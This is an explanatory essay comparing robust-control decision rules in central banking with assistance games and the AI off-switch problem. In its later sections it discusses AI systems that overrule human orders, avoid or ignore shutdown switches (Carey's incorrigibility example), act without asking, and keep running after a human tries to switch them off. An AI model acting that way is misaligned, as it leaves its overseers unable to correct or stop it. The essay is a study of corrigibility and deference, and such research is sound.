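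Regan and Boutilier compare two ways of choosing the question. The simpler one selects the reward with the widest range of possible values. The other also considers how often the situation would come up, either under the agent's current policy or under the policy that would make the agent most regret its current one. Suppose Alice's assistant has a wide range of possible values for a hotel gym and a narrower one for a quiet room, but no hotel she could stay in has a gym. Using the simpler method, the assistant would ask about the gym, although her answer couldn't affect any booking. Using the other, it would ask about the quiet room.

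In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the second method needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a policy that was provably the best. The ranges were then still 68% of their original total width. The simpler method narrowed them to 16% but reduced regret more slowly. A larger problem, in which an agent shared computing resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of situation and action. The second method brought regret almost to zero after 200 questions and asked about only 12% of the combinations.

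Regan and Boutilier also tested agents that chose policies by their worst-case reward. In the server problem, such an agent asked about 68% of the combinations when it chose its questions by the corresponding method. After the first few questions, the regret-based agent achieved a higher worst-case reward than the agents trying to maximise it, because it had asked more useful questions. A worst-case agent concentrates on the rewards that could make its own cautious policy turn out badly, and may never ask about a reward that would give it reason to change that policy.

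These experiments make asking look easier than it is, because the simulated users always answered correctly and the only penalty for asking was the time it took. Seeking answers also differs from deferring to the user. She supplies information about rewards but cannot approve or reject the policy the agent finally chooses.

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) come closer to deference. Their example is a robot that a user has told to turn off a switch. It might disturb other things on the way, such as a carpet or some boxes, and it doesn't know whether the user would mind. Zhang and colleagues require the robot to change only what the user has explicitly permitted. It can ask about other side effects, and it chooses its question by minimax regret.

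Here the pessimism gives the robot a reason to ask. It treats everything without permission as forbidden, which rules out some of its best plans unless the user consents. Suppose the best plan it already has permission for is worth 20, and a plan that moves one box would be worth 50. The user's answer about the box could then be worth 30. If the designer had let the robot assume that unmentioned side effects were acceptable, it would move the box without asking. If moving the box would gain nothing, the robot has no reason to ask and leaves the box alone. The user also has real control, because the robot can't move the box unless she agrees.

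The result depends on someone listing in advance the features that the robot might change, and on the user understanding the question. *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, a shorter account of the same work by Zhang and colleagues, reports that their method is faster than a more exhaustive search and finds better questions than the best known shortcut. In some problems, every plan has a side effect that the robot isn't sure is safe. For these, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints in Markov Decision Processes*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, seeks a way to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

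### When options cannot be ranked

Maxmin and minimax regret always give the agent a ranking, even when the evidence doesn't support one. A third approach lets it leave some options unranked. Most theories of choice require completeness, meaning that for any two acts, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) dropped this requirement. In his theory, a person has a set of probability distributions, as in maxmin expected utility, but prefers one act to another only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

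Such a person still has to do something when two acts are unranked. Bewley therefore assumed inertia, meaning that a person gives up the status quo only for an alternative they prefer to it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues instead assume caution, meaning that an undecided person chooses an act with a certain result. Under inertia, an undecided person may keep a very risky status quo.

Suppose the assistant in the original hotel example follows Bewley's theory. As before, *p* is the probability that Alice wants the room and *e* is the probability that she gives the wrong answer. Asking her is better than booking at once by

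40(1 − *p*)(1 − *e*) − 60*pe*.

The first term is the harm that her correct refusals prevent, and the second is what she loses through mistaken ones. If *e* is 0 and *p* is between 0.3 and 0.8, asking is better than both booking and staying off under every distribution, so the assistant asks whatever the status quo is. If Alice might make mistakes, the assistant's choice can depend on the status quo.

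| Range of *p* | Highest *e* | Maxmin | Inertia, status quo is staying off | Inertia, status quo is booking | Inertia, status quo is asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 0 | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.5 | Stays off | Stays off | Books | Asks |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.2 | Books | Books or asks | Books | Asks |

In the last row, booking and asking are both better than staying off under every distribution, but neither is always better than the other. Under Bewley's theory, the assistant should give up the status quo, but the theory doesn't determine whether it should book or ask.

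An assistant whose status quo is to ask keeps asking in all three rows, including the two where a maxmin assistant stops if Alice might be wrong. It can't prefer booking while it thinks Alice might never make mistakes, because asking would then be better by 40(1 − *p*). To book without asking in the last row, it would have to be sure that she was wrong more than about 10.5% of the time. Inertia can therefore make deference much more durable than maxmin does. But it protects every status quo equally well, so an assistant that is used to booking on its own will keep doing that, and whether an assistant defers depends on the status quo someone chose for it.

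### When the human cannot rank them either

Alice's preferences may be incomplete too. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* examines one such case, where she can't tell apart two options that are almost equally good. If the robot defers to her, there are two possible payoffs, one for each option, with a small penalty because she hasn't settled on either. Under a cautious criterion, the robot defers only if the lower payoff is at least as good as acting or doing nothing, while under a permissive criterion only the higher payoff has to be that good. Judging her answer by its worst case again makes the robot less willing to defer.

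The same paper tests how much the robot's own limitations matter, in 1,000 simulations where the human has a single utility function. In each, the robot learned about that function from 30 choices that contained errors. A robot that kept only its best estimate never found it best to defer. Three other versions tracked their uncertainty with varying accuracy but made similar decisions, so even a rough measure of uncertainty was much better than none.

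Incomparability can also arise because Alice cares about several things and has no fixed way to trade them off. Suppose the hotel is worth +60 to her in comfort and −40 in money, and she has to answer yes or no. She might weigh comfort by *w* and money by 1 − *w*, which makes the booking worth 100*w* − 40. If *w* varies uniformly between 0.3 and 0.6 from one occasion to the next, she will say yes to the same offer two thirds of the time.

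*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that a fully rational human who resolves her conflicts in this way will seem to the assistant to make random errors, and that the errors will seem larger when the conflict is sharper. An assistant that was certain of her utility would then refuse to defer to her. Developers usually create this problem when they collect preference data for language models, because they don't let people say that they can't compare two answers.

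The paper's solution is to let Alice say that neither option is better. She then keeps the status quo unless the new act is better, so she follows a form of inertia herself. The assistant still has definite probabilities, but they now cover several utility functions at once, and it judges its options by all of them. If Alice makes no mistakes, no other option dominates deferring, whether or not the assistant is uncertain. If she makes mistakes and the assistant is certain of her utilities, another option always dominates deferring.

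The first of these results is weaker than the original theorem about a rational human, in which waiting was at least as good as every other option. Suppose the assistant knows that booking the hotel at once would give Alice +60 in comfort and −40 in money. If it asks, she will keep the status quo, which is worth 0 in both. Neither result dominates the other, so the assistant may ask, but the theory also allows it to book. The paper's answer is that an assistant with unranked options takes no action, which is passivity. The paper also predicts that an assistant with several utilities to learn will defer more often because it will be more uncertain, but doesn't prove this. Bewley's inertia would make the assistant defer in this example, as long as its designers had made asking Alice the status quo.

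## Which failures does robust control leave out of sight?

A worst-case agent has no particular reason to ask for help unless its designers give it one, for example by adding a mentor or a habit of asking. Economists found other weaknesses in robust control while arguing about whether central banks should use it. Only some of these come from the worst-case rule, so an agent that is unsure of its objective and maximises expected utility may still have the others.

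### A policy can be robust and serve the wrong goal

Christopher Sims (2001), in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, objected to the loss functions in the early studies of robust monetary policy. Giannoni, Onatski and Stock, and Hansen and Sargent all treated a rise in output above its normal level as just as bad as an equal fall below it, which keeps the mathematics simple. But taxes and monopolies may hold normal output below the level people would prefer, and a little extra output would then be a gain.

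Suppose a central bank has two models and two policies that both keep inflation on target under either model. The first policy holds output exactly at its normal level. The second raises output by one point under one model and two under the other. If the loss is the square of the distance from normal output, the largest loss is 0 for the first policy and 4 for the second, so a bank using robust control picks the first. If people would welcome the extra output, the second policy is better under both models. Adding more models wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the bank would use the same loss to judge the policies under each one.

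One defence of robust control is that a legislature sets the central bank's mandate, and robust control helps the bank carry it out when it can't be sure how the economy works. This division of labour is reasonable if the loss function expresses the mandate accurately. But the economists who wrote the models introduced the symmetry that Sims criticises, and robust control gave them no reason to re-examine it.

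An assistance game is meant to prevent this kind of failure. The agent would treat the squared loss as evidence of what people want, as the lava robot treated its written reward function, and might find out whether people mind extra output before choosing a policy. It would still need to have considered a loss function under which extra output lowers the loss. Taking the worst case over several loss functions is a less reliable remedy, because unless they share a zero point, the result depends on how each one is written.

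### Minor doubts can crowd out major ones

Sims also thought that the early studies sought robustness to the wrong things, because they examined doubts about a model's coefficients while taking more important features of the economy for granted. He named two gaps in economists' knowledge that he considered much larger, and admitted that his choice was controversial.

One question left out of sight is whether steady inflation affects output in the long run. There was weak evidence that modestly higher inflation reduces output or productivity growth, and weak evidence that it raises them, but Onatski and Stock's model ruled out any long-run effect. The other question is whether prices can fall in a spiral that the central bank can't stop. Interest rates can't go far below zero, and once they reach that limit, controlling prices depends largely on the government's budget. Sims cited the United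 States in the 1930s and Japan around 2000 as cases where the budget had come close to making such a spiral possible.

The models in these studies are linear approximations, so they have no lower limit on interest rates. Applied literally, Giannoni's robust rule cuts the interest rate by 8.29 points when inflation falls one point below target, compared with 2.22 points for a bank that trusts the model. If the rate is normally 4%, the bank can make the smaller cut but not the larger one. Giannoni's loss function penalizes large swings in the rate, but it doesn't rule out cuts that the bank can't make.

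Describing an economy only by its movements around a normal level can hide a large effect of doubt. Sims shows this with a version of Brainard's problem. Suppose the effect of a central bank's instrument averages 1 with a variance of 0.25, so the bank offsets 0.8 points of every point of inflationary pressure. This pressure is normally 4 points and has just risen to 5. A bank that was sure of its instrument would raise its setting from 4 to 5, while the doubtful bank raises it from 3.2 to 4. Doubt therefore lowers the normal setting by 0.8 points but the response to the news by only 0.2 points, and a model that takes the normal setting as given includes only the smaller effect.

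The minimax rule doesn't require such a narrow set of models, and a bank could include one in which prices spiral downwards. Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve official, described a real decision of this kind. In 2003, the Fed feared that a further fall in inflation might leave the economy weak with interest rates stuck at zero. Partly for that reason, it cut its rate to an unusually low level and held it there for a long time. Worst-case thinking addressed one of Sims's major doubts in this case, but the policymakers had to identify the danger themselves. A formula that searches near a benchmark would have found it only if the benchmark, or the amount of distrust, already allowed for something that bad.

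Using several complete models is of limited help when they share an assumption. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, compared four models developed by economists at the European Central Bank. The models differed in how long inflation lasts and how people form expectations, but in all of them monetary policy had no long-run effect on output. A policy that was robust across all four would therefore still leave out Sims's first doubt.

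An agent unsure of its objective fails in the same way. The robot that makes office supplies considers every relative value of paperclips and staples, but not the possibility that the human wants neither. Its list of objectives limits what it can doubt, just as the benchmark limits what a central bank can doubt.

### Improbable models can decide the policy

Svensson's *Robust Control Made Simple* (2000) shows how much can depend on the edge of the set. In his model, inflation next period is *γ* times its current level, plus *α* times the output gap, plus a shock. To keep a weighted sum of the variances of inflation and output low, the bank pushes output *f* points below normal for every point of inflation.

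Suppose the two variances have equal weight, *α* could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, and *γ* could be anything from 0.8 to 1. A bank that trusted the midpoints would set *f* at 0.63. A robust bank sets it at 0.90, as if it were certain that *α* was 0.2 and *γ* was 1. Of all the possible values, these make inflation last longest and give output the least effect on it. The robust bank makes the same choice whether the chance that the true values are near these is one in ten or one in a million. Svensson therefore warns that very unlikely models can dominate the outcome.

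Barlevy replies that a bank uses the minimax rule because it can't assign probabilities, so it has no basis for calling the worst case improbable. Even if similar events have been rare, nobody can prove to a worried policymaker that this time isn't different. Barlevy adds that a policy designed for the worst case often does well in nearby cases. In the example above, the robust policy lowers the loss by about 7% at the corner and raises it by about 6% if the midpoints are right.

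He illustrates the reply with a puzzle from the mathematician Richard Bellman. A hiker wakes up in a forest one mile from a straight road but doesn't know in which direction it lies. If he walks one mile and then follows a circle around his starting point, he will reach the road within 7.28 miles. The minimax path guarantees that he reaches it within about 6.40 miles. It is designed for the case where he tries every wrong direction first. The puzzle gives no odds for where the road is, so he has no basis for ruling that case out, even though it sounds unlikely.

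The reply works better for the hiker than for a central bank. The puzzle specifies where the road could be, but a bank has to choose which models to include in its set. If it adds a more extreme model, its policy may change even though it has learned nothing new. Barlevy recognises that the choice of set is somewhat arbitrary, and suggests leaving out models that past data can easily reject.

Kuester and Wieland tested the minimax rule on four models of the economy. A rule designed for one model could make the economy unstable in another, so the central bank had good reason to guard against relying on the wrong one. Compared with a rule that gave the models equal weight, the minimax rule reduced the worst-case loss by at most 7%, and each 1% reduction raised the average loss by roughly 1%. They calculated that a bank minimising its average loss would choose the minimax rule if the probabilities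 it assigned to the models heavily favoured the one that was hardest to stabilise. The minimax rule was also more sensitive to small mistakes in carrying it out.

Sims had recommended such a calculation as the proper use of minimax methods. A bank can examine the beliefs that would justify a robust policy and discard the policy if those beliefs make no sense. But Barlevy points out that such beliefs don't always exist. In the forest puzzle, no set of probabilities for the road's position makes the minimax path the shortest on average.

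Assigning probabilities to models doesn't stop an unlikely one from influencing policy either, because it can still affect the decision if it predicts a large enough loss. Cogley and Sargent (2004), in *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation*, explain why the Federal Reserve was slow to adopt low inflation after the statistical evidence had come to favour a model that recommended it. In their account, the bank keeps updating the probabilities of three competing models, and its uncertainty about which is right delays the change.

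The same can happen to an assistant that is unsure what Alice wants. Suppose it decides there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the hotel booking would leave her 30,000 worse off. The expected utility of booking falls from 20 to about −10, so an assistant that can't ask won't book. If it can ask, and Alice is always right, asking is still worth about 36. The remote possibility gives it a stronger reason to defer, because booking at once has become much worse while the value of asking has hardly changed.

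### A tiny change can switch the policy off

In Barlevy's version of Brainard's problem, the robust response to inflation two points above target falls from 3.3 points to zero when the weakest effect the bank considers possible for its instrument moves from 0.01 to −0.01. Barlevy explains that the bank is almost indifferent between the two responses at this threshold. If the weakest possible effect is exactly zero, every response between them has the same worst case, in which the instrument has no effect.

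A bank can avoid this by giving the possible models probabilities and then adding extra weight for the worst outcome, as Kuester and Wieland recommend. Suppose the bank gives half the weight to its loss if the benchmark is right and half to its worst-case loss. It then raises the rate by 2.02 points when the weakest effect is 0.01 and by 1.98 points when it is −0.01, so the jump disappears. But the bank must trust its benchmark enough to give it some weight, which the strict minimax rule doesn't require.

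An expected-utility assistant also makes abrupt choices when its options are all or nothing. In the hotel example, it books at once if Alice answers correctly less than 69% of the time and otherwise asks her. Near this threshold, though, its expected loss from choosing the wrong option is almost zero. The bank that does nothing, by contrast, gives up a two-point rise that would put inflation exactly on target if its benchmark were right. An agent that took the worst case over objectives could lose just as much when its choice jumps.

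### Sure losses

Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a person who would prefer one act after learning that an event had happened, and would also prefer it after learning that the event hadn't, should prefer that act before she knows. Maxmin expected utility violates this principle. Sims warns that an agent who applies maxmin afresh to each choice can therefore accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together are certain to lose money.

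Suppose an agent owns two tickets on a draw from Ellsberg's urn with the unknown mix of red and black balls. One pays 100 if the ball is red, and the other pays 100 if it is black, so the pair is certain to pay 100. If any mix is possible, each ticket has a worst-case expected value of 0. An agent that judges each sale separately by its worst case will sell either ticket for 1, and after two sales it has 2 instead of 100. An agent with a definite probability for red couldn't make this mistake, because a low value for one ticket would imply a high value for the other.

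A maxmin agent can protect itself here by considering everything it owns, because it then sees that selling one ticket would turn a guaranteed 100 into a gamble. Protecting itself is harder when information arrives between choices. Siniscalchi defends only agents that foresee how their preferences will change, which excludes the player who pays for information and then abandons her plan. He thinks rational people must at least avoid options that are worse in every case.

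Some other repairs also have odd results. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find that agents who keep to their plans by discarding inconvenient beliefs respond to sunk costs. Suppose Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A player may pay a fee that entitles her to 100 if the ball drawn is yellow. She then learns whether it is yellow, and if it isn't, she bets on red or black for a prize of 100.

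If the fee is 30, her best plan is to pay it and later bet on black, which is worth 67 − 30 = 37. If the fee is 35, she does better to keep her money and bet on red, which is worth 33. When she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she bets on black in the first case and on red in the second, even though her information and the remaining prizes are the same in both. Siniscalchi answers that such an agent has accepted this dependence on earlier choices in order to keep its plans, though he shares some of the misgivings about it.

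Epstein and Schneider's rectangular sets avoid the problem in many single-person choices. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) gives an example of a game in which their method restores consistency, but then extends the example to a game in which the method can't restore it.

Barlevy replies more broadly that the sure-thing principle is a matter of taste. If a policymaker understands that her preferences expose her to a Dutch book and still wants to keep them, nobody can show that she is wrong. He adds that some kinds of Dutch book also work against people who maximise expected utility. Sims would hold a central bank to a higher standard than someone choosing a washing machine, and he sees no reason to recommend that policymakers deliberately violate the principle. Barlevy's appeal to taste is convincing for a person gambling with her own money, but it is weaker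 for a central bank or an assistant because other people bear the losses.

An agent with definite probabilities for Alice's possible tastes obeys the sure-thing principle, so uncertainty about the objective doesn't cause this failure. If the agent used the worst case instead, it could treat her reservations like the tickets, giving up one that is valuable only if she wants quiet and then another that is valuable only if she wants company, although she is certain to want one or the other.

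### Caution that others anticipate

Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, defended gradual policy in 2019 by saying that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) shows that this can be bad advice when other people know how the bank will move. The paper's argument is about Brainard's attenuation, where the bank has definite probabilities, not about the minimax rule.

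Brainard's model leaves out the public's expectations. If firms expect inflation, they raise prices in advance, so expected inflation adds to actual inflation. Let *e* be the amount by which the public expects inflation to exceed its target. The gap between inflation and its target is then

*y* = *x* + *e* − *kr*,

where *r* is now the change in the real interest rate, which is the interest rate after subtracting expected inflation. Suppose again that *x* is 2, and that the bank thinks *k* averages 1 with a variance of 0.25. It takes *e* as given and offsets 0.8 of the total pressure. Suppose also that the public knows *k* is in fact 1.

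If the shock is a surprise, *e* is zero. The bank raises the rate by 1.6 points and accepts a gap of 0.4, as in the original example. If the public sees the shock coming, it also foresees the gap of 0.4 and builds it into prices, which raises the total pressure to 2.4. The bank then raises the rate by 1.92 points and leaves a gap of 0.48, which the public also foresees. This continues until expected inflation is 0.5 points above target. At that point the bank raises the rate by the full two points it wanted to avoid, and inflation is still half a point too high.

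| Shock | Bank's attitude to doubt about *k* | Rise in real rate | Average gap | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Attenuates | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Surprise | Ignores it | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Foreseen | Attenuates | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Foreseen | Ignores it | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |

Dupraz and colleagues call this the cautiousness bias. If expectations adjust slowly, the bank can respond less strongly at first, but it eventually has to make the full move. It may even have to move its nominal interest rate further than if it had ignored its doubts. When inflation is too low, a bank that tries to cut interest rates gently could therefore reach the lower limit that Sims worried about.

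A central bank that could commit itself in advance would respond fully to foreseen shocks and attenuate only its response to surprises. If it can't commit, Dupraz and colleagues recommend appointing a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does, unless every shock surprises the public. In *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024), a short summary for the Banque de France, they accept that attenuation is wise when people don't anticipate a systematic under-reaction. They also accept that there may be other arguments for moving gradually, such as the damage that sudden changes in interest rates can do to banks' profits.

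A robust bank could face the same problem if its range of models led it to attenuate its response. If it thinks the instrument's effect is between 0.5 and 2, it also offsets 0.8 of the pressure, so a public that knows the effect is 1 will again expect inflation above target. If the range were symmetric around 1, the bank would offset all of the pressure and there would be no bias.

If Alice expects an assistant to ask about every booking, she may stop telling it her plans in advance, which would leave it with more to ask about. In an assistance game, the best joint plan takes this reaction into account. But an assistant that learned how much Alice usually tells it, and assumed this would never change, could increase its own uncertainty by asking.

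## Which failures does objective uncertainty leave out of sight?

An agent in an assistance game, unlike one using robust control, is uncertain about its objective, but it takes for granted much of what it relies on to learn that objective. The theorem supporting asking Alice assumes that her answer is correct, that the assistant's list of things she might want includes what she does want, and that she knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. It also covers only a single decision in which only Alice can tell the assistant what she wants. Being unsure what she wants doesn't alert the assistant when one of these assumptions fails.

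### Wrong answers

Neth's second argument applies even to an assistant that maximises expected utility and updates perfectly. All it requires is that Alice's answer is sometimes wrong. In the example of a booking worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, a room she wants is worth 45 on average and one she doesn't want is worth −5. Let *ε* be the probability that the assistant receives the opposite of the true answer. If it must do as the answer indicates, asking is worth

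0.9(1 − *ε*) × 45 − 0.1*ε* × 5 = 40.5 − 41*ε*.

Booking at once is worth 40, so asking is better only if *ε* is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. If the booking could be worth anything from −1 to 99, the limit is about one error in ten thousand. Neth points out that a similar example exists for any error rate above zero.

Answers can be wrong for many reasons. The assistant may mishear Alice, or she may deceive it or herself about what she wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* finds that a human has no incentive to lie to a machine that shares her utility function, but this doesn't rule out mishearing or self-deception. Neth argues that if designers made the assistant assume every answer is true, it would have a poor model of people and would do badly at tasks like the negotiation game Diplomacy, where players bluff.

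The assistant objects only to having to obey. If *ε* is 2%, it would lose nothing by hearing the answer, but it would book even if the answer were no.

A worst-case rule can reduce this failure or make it worse. As in the earlier maxmin examples, ambiguity about Alice's reliability makes the assistant less willing to ask, and ambiguity about what she wants makes it more willing.

### When disobedience helps

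Defenders of assistance games can reply that a machine should sometimes overrule a person who makes mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who orders an action at each step and a robot that decides whether to carry it out. The robot treats her orders as evidence of what she wants, then takes the action that looks best on that evidence. The paper proves that unless the human is perfectly rational, the best such robot gives her a higher reward than one that always obeys.

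They also simulated a robot that chose among ten actions, each described by ten features. As the robot learned, it earned more reward and obeyed less, until it followed an order only when the order was the best one for the human. A human who made more mistakes had more to gain in the end, but the gain took longer because her orders were poorer evidence of what she wanted.

Neth accepts that an assistant that overrules Alice may be acting rationally given its beliefs. If it started out nearly sure that she wanted the room, her refusal probably is a mistake. But this is reassuring only if its prior, the probabilities it started with, was reasonable. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from writing down the correct reward function, and writing down the correct prior over people's preferences may be just as hard. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which a machine has a plan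 to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough that people would accept this, and doubts their answers enough, it goes ahead without asking. Even if machines almost always deferred, one such exception could be irreversible.

So the defenders' reply is correct about a machine with a good model of people, but it moves the difficulty into the model.

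### Wrong models of what people want

Milli and colleagues tested robots with incorrect models of what the human cared about. A robot whose model lacked some of the relevant features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards models with too many features.

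A missing feature can make a robot disobedient. Suppose, for example, that a robot booking a hotel for Alice scores hotels only on size and comfort, and three hotels score −1, 0 and 1 on both. The robot assumes that Alice's utility is a weighted sum of the two scores. If the weights add up to *s*, the hotels are worth −*s*, 0 and *s*, so the middle one is never better than both of the others. Alice tells the robot to book the middle hotel because it is quiet. No weights make that hotel the best of the three, so the robot treats her order as a mistake and books another.

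Taking the worst case over the weights might hide the problem for a while. If *s* could be anything from −1 to 1, either extreme hotel might be worth −1, so a maxmin assistant books the middle one, which is the right hotel only by luck. Once it learns that *s* is at least 0.5, it books the largest hotel whatever she orders.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features in the model of a robot that acts on whichever preferences make the human's orders most likely. If its model is adequate, the robot should follow nearly any order when that order is its only evidence. So the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how many it would have followed if each had been its only evidence. If it would have refused many, its model probably lacks something, so it keeps obeying. In their simulations, this robot did better than one that skipped the test when features were missing, and just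 as well when none were.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that the test would miss. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one, and performs the bad one whenever it intends either. Because it sees only one action, it predicts the human's orders perfectly and passes the test. It then performs the bad action forever, so if the good action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

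Carey's main example is a sign error. An assistant can choose a safe act worth 1 or a risky act worth 2 − 52*θ*, where *θ* is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming mistake makes the assistant use 2 + 52*θ* instead. It then believes the risky act is worth either 2 or 54, so it chooses that act whatever it learns about *θ*. In 5% of cases, the formula is wrong and *θ* is 1, so the human loses 50. This lowers her average by 2.5, which is more than she can gain from all the other cases together.

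Giving the human an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty assistant has no incentive to obey it. For each of several repairs, Carey checks whether the human has any strategy that leaves her better off on average than having no assistant.

| Safeguard | What the faulty assistant does when the risky act would be harmful | Can the human come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| A shutdown order it may ignore | Carries on | No |
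| Shutdown hard-coded | Shuts down | Yes, by 0.9 |
| Shutdown hard-coded, but the assistant can avoid the switch | Avoids the switch | No |
| A large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working assistant | No, she gets 0 |
| Compensation for what it loses by shutting down, when avoiding the switch costs a little | Shuts down | Yes, by 0.9 |
| The same compensation, when avoiding the switch brings a small benefit | Avoids the switch | No |

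Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being free of errors. He would prefer a small module that is simple enough to verify and can override everything else. He would also want the assistant to have no reason to remove the module and a small reason to keep it.

A worst-case rule applied only to *θ* does not prevent this failure, because under the faulty formula the risky act is worth at least 2 and the safe act only 1. The rule does help if the formulas the assistant considers include the correct one. The risky act's worst case is then −50, and the assistant chooses the safe act even if it thinks the correct formula is very unlikely. An expected-utility assistant that gave the faulty formula a probability of 0.9 would still choose the risky act after learning that *θ* was 1. But in Carey's example nobody has told the assistant that the sign might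 be wrong.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the assistant knows. In its main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that suits one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

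| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. On version 1.0, unknown code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. Averaged over the two versions, the two of them get 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. Its request then tells her that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average is now

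(3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

The user is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the assistant, yet the best plan has the assistant act alone half the time. This plan scores 3 more than always asking when legacy code is paired with version 1.0, and the same in the other three cases. It is therefore at least as good whatever the probabilities are, so considering the worst case over them gives no reason to return to always asking. Extreme pessimism would only lead the user and assistant to run nothing.

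If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, she could make every decision herself and they would get 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it sees, there is a best plan in which it always defers. If the user can pass on everything she sees, there is a best plan in which it never defers. When neither can pass on everything, giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a version of the example with three operating systems, the assistant always asks when the user knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the full number, the average rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant now runs one kind of code without asking.

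The same can happen when the two sides can communicate a little more. Suppose Alice's assistant has found an ordinary hotel, a business hotel or a family hotel. Alice knows whether her trip is for work, with her family, or likely to fall through. All nine combinations of hotel and trip are equally likely.

| Alice's trip | Ordinary hotel | Business hotel | Family hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| For work | +2 | +6 | −2 |
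| Likely to fall through | −1 | −6 | −6 |
| With family | +2 | −2 | +6 |

If the assistant can ask for approval but can't describe the hotel, its best plan is always to ask. Alice agrees unless the trip is likely to fall through, and the average is 12/9. If the assistant can also attach one of two labels to its request, it should use them to distinguish the business hotel from the family hotel, because confusing those is the worst mistake. That leaves no label for the ordinary hotel. If it shared one, Alice would sometimes turn it down even when it would have suited her, so the assistant books it without asking. The average rises to 15/9. With a third label, the assistant goes back to asking every time, and the average is 16/9.

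Garber and colleagues prove that a single extra message can turn an assistant that always waits into one that hardly ever waits. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also warn that the payoff in their model may not capture everything the human cares about, so an assistant that acts alone to raise it may not be serving her.

### Deference that runs out

An assistant that learns from people has less left to learn over time. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the resulting difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a machine that is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to switch it off. The machine concludes that blue paperclips were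 wrong. It could let people switch it off and pursue their own goals, or it could stay on, find out which of the other two they want, and make that.

Suppose the machine achieves 100 if it pursues the right goal and 0 if it pursues the wrong one, while people would achieve 60 without it. Guessing between the two remaining goals is worth 50 on average, so switching off is better than guessing. Staying on to learn the right goal first is worth 100 minus whatever is lost while learning, so it is better than switching off unless that loss is more than 40.

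If one of the two goals is correct, people should also want the machine to stay on. If neither is correct because people have no use for paperclips or staples, they lose the 60 they would otherwise have achieved. The machine's calculation is the same in both cases.

Russell answered that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior assigned zero probability to every better one. He added that a machine whose final goal was off by 0.1% might still give people 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve alone. He also argued that if staying on to observe is harmless, there is no problem, and if it might not be, the machine has a reason to ask about that too. Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops asking when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He believes any learning rule people can currently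 write down would by then have settled far from human values. Astral Codex Ten identifies the crux as whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

Recent work supports Yudkowsky's point that an assistant can run out of evidence while still uncertain about its objective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* notes that choices reveal only the order of someone's preferences. An assistant could learn that Alice prefers a quiet room to a cheap one, but not by how much. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies behaviour that fits more than one goal. Suppose one hotel is the single best choice if Alice cares about quiet, but ties with another for best if she cares about price. She books the first. If the assistant began with even odds, its probability that she cares about quiet rises only to two thirds, even if it assumes she is perfectly rational.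 If it began at 0.1, the probability rises only to 0.18, so the assistant continues planning for someone who cares about price. The paper proposes that the human choose her actions partly to teach the assistant, and that the assistant interpret them with this in mind.

Russell's answer depends on a good prior, and so does his reply to human error. Deference can't protect people from a bad prior if that prior also determines when the machine stops deferring. None of this proves that a machine's final goal would be disastrous.

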